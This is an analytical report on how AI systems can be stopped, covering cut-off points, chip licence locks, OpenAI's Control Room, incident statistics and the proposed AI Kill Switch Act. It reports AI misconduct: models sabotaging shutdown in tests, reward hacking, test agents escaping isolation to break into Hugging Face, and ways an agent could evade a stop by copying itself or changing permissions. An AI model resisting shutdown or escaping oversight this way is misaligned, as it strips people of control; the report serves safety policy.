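The proposals for making a machine accept shutdown all depend on training or programming it to have particular beliefs or preferences. Developers don't yet have a reliable way to check whether a machine has them, and Perez concludes that engineers have made progress on resistance to shutdown but have not found a robust solution. If an off switch works only when the model has the right goals, it could fail when people need it because the model has the wrong ones.

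MuZero suggests a more dependable approach, which is to make the system unable to interfere with being switched off, so that its goals don't matter. The stop for an AI agent should therefore sit outside the model, where people or a simple separate program can cut off the agent's access without its cooperation, just as a plant's shutdown system doesn't rely on the ordinary controls. Carey's example shows that the agent must also have no way around the stop. An agent that can change its own permissions, create new accounts or start copies of itself elsewhere may be able to get around it.

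Training a model to accept shutdown is still worthwhile as a second protection alongside an outside stop, but both may fail together, because a model that ignores a request to stop may also tamper with the outside stop. If such a model could always disable the outside stop, having one would add no protection.

Keeping an off switch out of an agent's reach limits the work the agent can do, because some of the access that would let it disable the switch is also useful for that work. An agent that manages a company's servers, for example, can do more with full administrator rights, but those rights might also let it restore its own access after someone revokes it.

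## What has happened when AI systems had to be stopped?

Engineers can place a stop at several points outside the model, but different organisations often control those points. The model may run on one company's servers and the agent's program on another's, so halting one can leave the other running.

### Where people can cut off an AI service

Perez identifies six places where somebody could halt a running agent. The table adapts his list.

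| Cut-off point | Who controls it | What decides the speed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's credentials | The agent's owner and the services that issued them | How long an existing login stays valid | Accounts with other services |
| Its tools | The company that deployed the agent | Whether the program checks its permissions at every step | Other tools that can do the same job |
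| The server running its program | The deploying company or a cloud operator | How soon the operator finds the right server | The same program restarted elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Usually the model's developer | How often the servers check whether a job may continue | The agent's program, and copies of the model that others run |
| The data centre's power | Its operator or the electricity company | Whether batteries and generators take over | Programs running in other buildings; a power cut may also destroy the logs |
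| The chips | The manufacturer or a regulator, if the chips have a lock | How often a chip needs a new licence | Chips without a lock |

None of these cuts undoes what the agent has already done, such as sending an email or making a payment. They may also take effect later than people expect. For example, if an email service checks an agent's credentials once an hour and an administrator revokes them five minutes after a check, the agent can keep sending email for another 55 minutes.

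MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an operator can use it to halt a single request, an agent or a whole company's account. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but a product like this can block only the credentials it manages.

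Telling the agent to stop is less dependable than any of these cuts. Perez describes more than 100,000 trials in which Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even after being told to allow shutdown. Those tests were artificial, but Perez also reports a real agent that obeyed too easily. It followed a stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give away its administrative privileges after he changed his display name to match the owner's.

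An AI system is hardest to shut down when other people have copies of it. A developer can switch off only the copies it controls, and if it has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone with suitable computers can run the model. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, say that preventing the use of a powerful model becomes very challenging once its weights are public. The remaining way to intervene is through the hardware the model runs on.

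### Switches in the chips

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Each chip would contain a security module that needed a new key from time to time. In a 2025 report that Perez quotes, James Petrie and Onni Aarne described a similar design in which the chip's built-in software would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator.

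A chip of this kind is fail-safe, so the regulator doesn't have to find it or send it a command. But if licences last a week, a chip will keep running for an average of three and a half days, and up to seven, after the regulator decides to stop renewing them. Licences that last an hour would stop chips much sooner, but then an hour-long fault at the licensing office would shut down every chip.

Locks in chips have other drawbacks:

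- A simple licence stops everything on the chip, including any harmless work that shares it with a dangerous agent.
- Chips already sold without the lock keep running.
- HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* warns that the switches could attract hackers and help repressive governments to shut down projects they dislike.
- If every chip trusts the same key, one theft could let a criminal disable them all or keep them all running, which would be a common-cause failure.

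Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants off switches built into the hardware. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, he points out that most safety work is in software and assumes that the hardware beneath it is reliable. He didn't claim that anyone had lost the ability to shut down an AI system. His concern is reasonable, because an agent that can break into the software controlling a data centre might interfere with an off switch that runs on that software.

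According to Axios, the think tank said that versions of this technology already existed but needed strengthening against sophisticated attacks. Barnett and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that favours an international halt to dangerous AI development, are less optimistic. They graded 35 measures that governments might use to bring about such a halt. They rated 15 as facing no technical hurdles and 12 as needing significant effort. The other eight, including controls built into chips, had no working prototypes.

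Barnett and colleagues consider mostly blunt measures ready, though they call their grades preliminary. Governments can track chip shipments, inspect data centres, and check by satellite or from electricity use that a chip factory has closed. Controls in the chips or in software, which might allow safe work to continue while stopping dangerous work, are among the least ready.

A measure can also be technically ready but politically out of reach. Shutting the world's advanced chip factories requires no new technology, but rival governments would have to agree to it, or one would have to force the others. The paper's proposed measures include tracking where leading researchers work, and it acknowledges that they would greatly expand international authority over AI. It argues that controlling dangerous AI after its release would be even more invasive, if it was possible at all. Better algorithms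 could also weaken any control over chips, since developers might eventually need so few that governments would have to monitor home computers.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday, 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic. According to press coverage that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

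Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it also cut off people the order didn't cover, such as American cyber-defenders who used Mythos 5. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality.

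The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger justified a stop. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government gave no specific details of the security concern in its letter and published no finding. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the bypass, but outsiders had no good way to judge who was right without the government's evidence.

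The models came back in stages. The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June, and Anthropic trained a new filter to block the bypass. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. The filter dealt with the known bypass, but that is little evidence of how many others exist.

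This stop was unusually easy because customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which the order didn't affect, and few could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days since its release. Anthropic also controlled access to the models. If it had published their weights, it could still have closed its own service within 90 minutes, but other people's copies would have kept running.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

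In July 2026, the people who stopped an AI system didn't know that it belonged to OpenAI. The company was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, using about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep apart. The agents found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data, with about 700 of them taking part. Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

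| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion, and discloses it without knowing its source |
| 19 or 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI shuts down the service that ran programs for its training |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledges its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish fuller reports |

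The dates of the attack come from OpenAI's technical report and press coverage. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a 'kill switch'* says OpenAI discovered the activity on 19 July, but other accounts give 20 July.

Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, protected the company by cutting off the intruders' access without first having to identify them. In 2012, Knight Capital's technicians instead looked for the fault while the orders continued. Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, however. OpenAI's training service ran for about another week after the attack, until someone who controlled it learned there was a reason to shut it down.

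At the time, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every test or training run that used tools. According to Axios, the company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, which gave a monitoring system many chances to detect them. But OpenAI designed the new system after learning what had happened, so the claim is weaker evidence that the system works than catching an unfamiliar attack would be.

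The incident also revealed a cut-off point that is not among Perez's six, the shared store of software through which the agents coordinated. OpenAI meant them to read the store but not change it. Blocking that channel would have left each agent running, but might have stopped them from acting together.

Thirty-one members of Congress asked OpenAI for its internal logs. The company refused, which Representative Greg Casar called "deeply concerning". The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research gave the public evidence beyond the company's own statements, but it was published six weeks after the attack.

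### From alarm to stop

OpenAI described its new procedure on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

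The rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but it lets the agents keep working during the 30 minutes. If a needless pause costs $20,000 and a timely stop would prevent $2 million of harm, the teams should pause whenever the chance of a real emergency is above about 1%. They could pause at once, investigate, and restart the job if the alarm was false.

OpenAI has since made the last step much faster. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a central system for stopping work on its research computers. Each job receives an identification number, and before a model answers a request from the job, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If someone has stopped the job, the model doesn't answer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds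 to stored permissions, which the company uses to handle the volume of requests.

Control Room is fail-safe. If it breaks down or an attacker disables it, every model it controls stops answering. That is reasonable for research, where an outage mainly causes delay, but would be harder to accept in a hospital that relied on the same models.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that stopping a job leaves the job's program running. The program can't get more output from the model, but it may still carry out instructions it has already received. Jobs also request their own identification numbers, so the stop works only if a stopped program can't get a new one.

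OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting suspicious activity, and the teams then have up to 30 minutes to decide. Control Room adds 35 seconds, about 1% of a possible total delay of just over an hour. OpenAI hopes to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but automating the decision would help much more. The company told Congress in September that it was working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

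Automatic shutdown would depend on how well the monitoring works, and the evidence on that is mixed. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations by agents that drifted gradually beyond their task, with an average of 3.7 steps' warning. Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed to be hard to catch. It caught eight of them every time and missed 20 every time. If the monitor had an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, it would miss the same attack ten times in a row only about once in 1,000. Chance therefore doesn't explain the 20 consistent misses, and running the same monitor again would not fix them. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several more weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

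### Decisions to hold systems back

A developer can avoid the difficulty of stopping a system by delaying its training or release. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. *Path to Astra*, a later OpenAI post, says that run restarted on 28 August.

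On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the level of hacking ability that its policy calls critical. It moved Astra into more secure environments and paused any work on the model that didn't meet the new requirements. In the following week, Astra's allocation of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, fell by 59.2%, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If Astra had been using less than about 23% of the processors, the total in use went up. A company can therefore pause work on one model without slowing its work overall.

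In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had paused training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools, after an agent in a training run bypassed a restriction on internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, OpenAI avoided a premature deployment by acting on its own test results before customers depended on the model.

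Anthropic has also delayed its own work. In February 2026 it undid some of the training of an earlier Mythos model after finding that the model had learned to earn rewards without doing what its trainers intended. In April it froze some of its training environments. It didn't disclose either delay until August, so outsiders can't reliably count how often developers pause.

In the same period, Anthropic weakened its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February that under its new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the July version, Anthropic promises to delay "as needed" in two of the three competitive situations it covers, according to Perez.

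The case for the change is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, and that an unconditional promise is worth little if the company would break it under pressure. But a promise that lapses when rivals are close protects least when companies are most tempted to rush. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view in the industry that no company can risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for pacing development.

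### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

To find out how often people stop harmful AI systems, Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents using questions he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

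In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. The other 241 stops came mostly from organisations using their authority:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 |
| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider's cut-off | 34 |
| An automatic or built-in technical stop | 32 |

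Perez does not count withdrawing a system as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping centre hit a small child and continued its patrol. The shopping centre took its robots out of service within days, but he classifies the case as having no stop.

He then asked what could have stopped the 972 systems. In 340 cases, as at Davis station, someone had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either the technology was missing or no one had the legal or institutional authority to make someone use technology that already existed.

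| Incidents with something missing | Authority | Technology | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **All 632** | **506** | **126** | **80%** |

The missing element also varied with the system's independence. It was authority in 87% of cases involving ordinary tools, but in only 14% of those involving agents, a term Perez uses broadly to include self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Giving regulators more power would therefore do little for many agents unless engineers also built a stop that could act in time.

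These figures depend partly on how Perez classified the incidents. He treated deepfakes and other harmful content spread through online platforms as cases of missing authority, although he accepted that technology can't reliably screen such content in advance. Moving 191 cases from missing authority to missing technology would make technology the more common gap. The two language models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled the disagreements by rules fixed in advance. He also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five.

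The database also contains few cases where operators quietly stopped a system before it did harm. Suppose 1,000 AI systems go wrong and their operators stop 900 before anyone outside notices. If the other 100 enter the database and 80 of them were never stopped, then 80% of the faulty systems in the database kept running, compared with 8% of all the faulty systems. Perez's result describes reported incidents, so a company can't use it to estimate how likely its own off switch is to work.

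The data are even less informative about the newest AI agents. Perez used the database as it stood in May 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. He found only two cases of a system resisting a stop: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that kept returning to a political subject after its operators tried to correct it. Of the 30 agents that lacked the technology needed to stop them, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents.

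## Who should have the power to stop an AI system?

Very few laws let anyone order a running AI system to stop. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements for stopping a system in seven. Three of these, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a running system. The other four let someone suspend a service, end a violation or revoke a licence.

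### What the law requires now

The best-known provision is Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that supply high-risk systems must let human overseers bring them to a safe halt through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure". Companies must provide this ability only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article also calls for companies to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, though Skitka's experiment suggests that awareness only partly prevents it.

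High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation.

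Even then, the button will be for the staff of the deployer, the organisation using the system, and no public authority will be able to press it. The deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Regulators can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, but they may give it up to fifteen working days to comply. The European Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

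The AI Act doesn't define a safe state. If someone stops an AI agent halfway through running a payroll, some staff will have been paid and others won't, and the Act gives no guidance on whether to finish the job, reverse it or leave it. Perez also points out that legal responsibility can move away from the company best able to stop the system. Suppose a recruitment firm puts its own name on a high-risk hiring system that runs on the original developer's servers. The firm takes over the provider's legal duties, but the developer still controls the servers. The developer must cooperate, but that duty is mainly meant to cover help with paperwork and compliance checks.

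South Korea has had an "emergency shutdown" provision since 2020. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. Perez doubts that the provision would work in an emergency, because no particular agency has the job of using it. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the function.

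Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides the responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. China's rules for human-like AI services require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. Chinese regulators can also order a suspension, though usually only after warnings and an order to correct the problem.

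American law has no equivalent. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report certain critical incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but neither law gives an official the power to stop the model. An executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement for the government to access new models before release, but bars using it to require approval. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 recommends internal controls and outside audits but doesn't mention how to halt a system. According to Perez, the closest thing to a stop is in a California law on labelling AI-generated content. Under that law, a company must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer include the required label.

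The US government has therefore relied on other means. In June 2026, it used export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, although it had no legal obligation to do so.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut down a model, its training and every modified version they controlled. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would do this and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill also extended the shutdown requirement to operators of large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

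Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others through an online service or software interface and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

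Under the bill, a covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. It would also have to consider, but not necessarily require, milder measures such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving its work to a backup.

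The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
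- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Any order must be proportionate, and the company carries it out itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would have neither its own off switch nor direct access to the company's servers. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, and officials must check that it has complied.

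Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The larger fine would ruin a company that only just met the revenue threshold of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company earning $20 billion a year from its model, or about $55 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop. The government could then ask a court to intervene, which would take time.

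Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. House Democrats had just elected him chair of their caucus, which should help him if he has to reintroduce it.

### Would the bill have worked in 2026?

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face break-in and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The text gives reasons to doubt both claims.

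Under the bill, a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began during OpenAI's test of its models' hacking abilities, so OpenAI could argue that the attack didn't count. The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which doesn't include another company's live servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a court might need months to settle the argument.

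The exclusion sensibly protects research into whether models will sabotage a shutdown. Without it, every act of sabotage in a test could become a reportable emergency, which would discourage companies from testing. The exclusion could instead end as soon as a test affected systems or people outside the test.

It is also unclear whether the bill covers the models involved. One was unreleased, and the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which gives the government a better argument, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 by then. But if the $500 million threshold applies to each model separately, a new model would be exempt at first, because it earned nothing in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered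 companies and systems by rule. But it can't change the definition of a covered incident this way, so Congress would have to fix the testing exclusion.

Even a perfectly drafted bill would not have stopped the attack, because the Secretary would have had no company to send an order to until OpenAI traced the agents to itself. The reporting deadline wouldn't have helped either, since the clock starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident, and OpenAI went public within about two days of that. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI acknowledged its role, although Nairametrics describes the bill as a direct response to OpenAI's disclosure. The earlier date may explain why the bill fits the incident so poorly.

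The bill fits the withdrawal of Fable 5 no better. The concern there was that users could get round the model's filters, whereas the covered incidents mostly involve a system acting against its developer's intentions. Officials could argue that a tricked model is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. But users regularly find new tricks, and on that reading almost any successful one would let the Secretary consider a shutdown order.

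### Government or company?

The strongest argument for government authority is that an AI company doesn't bear all the harm its system may cause. The company loses revenue whenever it shuts the system down, while much of the benefit goes to other people, so it will tend to wait for stronger evidence than those people would want. It may also worry that a rival will keep its own system running. An official doesn't lose sales by ordering a shutdown, and can order several companies to shut down their systems at once.

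Lieu adds that the government will intervene in an emergency anyway, so Congress should decide in advance how it should do so. He argues that in June officials had to use "a blunt trade instrument" with no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Moran presents the bill as a way to keep human control while AI continues to advance. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, argues that companies able to shut down their agents will more easily win customers' trust.

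Companies have a good claim to make the first decision because they can act faster and know more about their own systems. OpenAI says its Control Room can stop a job in 35 seconds. The Secretary would need to learn what was happening, consult two other officials and send an order, which the company's engineers would still have to carry out. In July, Hugging Face protected itself and OpenAI shut down its own training service, apparently without an order. If only officials could authorise a stop, engineers might hesitate when they should act.

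But leaving the decision entirely to companies requires trust that they have not fully earned. Perez found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI dealt with delaying a model's development or release, not with halting one already in use. OpenAI announced Control Room a month after he wrote, so company practice can improve quickly, but a company can abandon a voluntary system just as quickly. The EU has a similar problem when it relies on deployers to decide whether they have reason to suspect a risk, because a deployer that doesn't look for problems will rarely find such a reason.

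A company can have the right to stop its own system while a government has the power to order a stop. Deciding who prevails when they disagree is harder, but it seems reasonable to let either one stop the system, since requiring both to agree would let the more reluctant one keep it running. This would also cause more needless stops, so it makes sense only where the system can stop safely and people have a fallback.

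Another objection is that lawmakers focus too much on the switch and too little on monitoring. Neither a minister nor an engineer can use a switch until somebody notices a problem, and in July almost all of the delay came before anyone noticed. The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to be able to stop their systems but doesn't require them to monitor them continuously. This is a serious gap, but monitoring can't replace the power to stop a system. Anthropic's tests showed that monitoring misses some attacks, so people also need a way to act on a report from a victim or a worried employee.

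### Fair process and the risk of misuse

In June 2026, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. In the statement Perez quotes, it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Anthropic had an interest in making the government's task harder, but these are ordinary standards for a public body that can close part of a business. The AI Kill Switch Act only partly meets them.

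The bill gives the government an explicit legal power and requires it to report to Congress on each order. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if there is no decision by then, the request is denied. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders, which makes sense if the danger is real, but if it isn't, a company earning $55 million a day could lose about $385 million in a week of waiting for an answer.

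The bill is less transparent about evidence. It doesn't say how sure the Secretary must be that an incident has occurred, or require the government to show the company its technical evidence. Confidential information that companies submit is exempt from freedom of information requests. Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working method of attack would help criminals. But outsiders might be unable to judge whether a shutdown was justified, as they were in June.

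A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company or to win an unrelated dispute, and vague grounds for an order would make that easier. The phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended" by the developer could describe a serious loss of control or a chatbot that keeps bringing up the wrong subject. The Secretary's orders must be proportionate, but a court would probably apply that requirement only after the company had complied.

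A shutdown can also harm people who had no part in the dispute. The bill requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules but, apart from the general duty to act proportionately, doesn't clearly require the Secretary to do so before each order. A hospital that relied on the model would receive a warning "to the extent practicable", but only the company could use the bill's appeal procedure. If many hospitals came to depend on the same model, officials might become reluctant to use their power at all.

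Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would create a federal department to approve powerful models before release. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that development of the most advanced systems would pause until the department was fully staffed and had set its rules. Both versions of the bill are in committee. Critics warn that slowing American development could make the country less competitive. Approval before release would make some emergency stops unnecessary, but it would give one department far more power than the AI Kill Switch Act does.

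Congress is also divided over how much authority to leave to the states. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers, such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu wants federal rules to set a minimum that states may exceed. States can act sooner than Congress, as California and New York did. But one state's shutdown order could affect users everywhere if the company, like Anthropic in June, couldn't separate one group of users from the rest.

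### What the proposals leave out

Rules for aircraft and rockets deal with several problems that the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't.

| Question | Example from an older regime | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence justifies a stop? | The FAA cited satellite data and wreckage when it grounded the 737 MAX | The Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred, with no stated standard of proof |
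| Does the stop work? | Draft FAA guidance requires an end-to-end test within 14 days before a rocket launch | Companies must maintain the ability to stop, but needn't test it |
| What if the stop was a mistake? | The FAA counts destroying a healthy rocket as a failure of the safety system | The company can appeal, but the bill provides no compensation and no review of what went wrong |
| When can the system restart? | The FAA required new software, checks and pilot training before the 737 MAX carried passengers again | No conditions and no time limit on an order |

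The bill's most serious omission is a testing requirement. A fault in a shutdown system can stay hidden until somebody needs the system, and the bill gives companies little reason to look for one. It excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A company that never tested its switch and first discovered a fault during an emergency might still avoid a penalty for failing to maintain the switch. Congress could require regular drills on live systems and limit the excuse to faults that companies find through their own tests. It could model the paperwork on the yearly review and certification in the SEC's market access rule.

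The bill also sets no time limit for stopping. It requires the company to preserve records, notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable", which could mean minutes or days. A single limit wouldn't suit every system, because a chatbot can stop at once but an agent that controls a power network may need to hand over its work first. The department could ask each company to state how long a safe stop takes and then time it in a drill.

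Restart conditions would protect both the public and the company. Anthropic and the government brought Fable 5 back without a written procedure, but the company couldn't know in advance what would satisfy the government. If a stop order had to specify the danger and the evidence that would show it had passed, the company could start on a repair immediately, and a court could more easily spot an order that was no longer needed.

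Perez finds that none of the laws and bills he examined provides for stopping an agent in several places at once. For example, an order under the AI Kill Switch Act could stop a developer's model but might leave the agent's program running at another company, and it would have little effect on downloaded copies of the model.

He proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at each place where someone could halt an agent, and an emergency public power over the infrastructure it runs on. Regulators and independent evaluators would have a legal right to the evidence they need to decide whether to stop it. Because any of these stops might fail, he also wants backup channels, ways to contain and repair the damage, and fallbacks that don't depend on AI.

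These proposals address the weaknesses of a single switch better than the bill does, but they are harder to carry out. Perez admits that an authority with power over every stopping point would need a working connection to each one, a plan for what order to use them in and a way to confirm that each had worked. Dividing the job among several agencies would make coordination harder. Power over infrastructure also needs tighter limits than power over a single model, because a regulator who shut down a data centre to stop one agent could cut off every other customer there.
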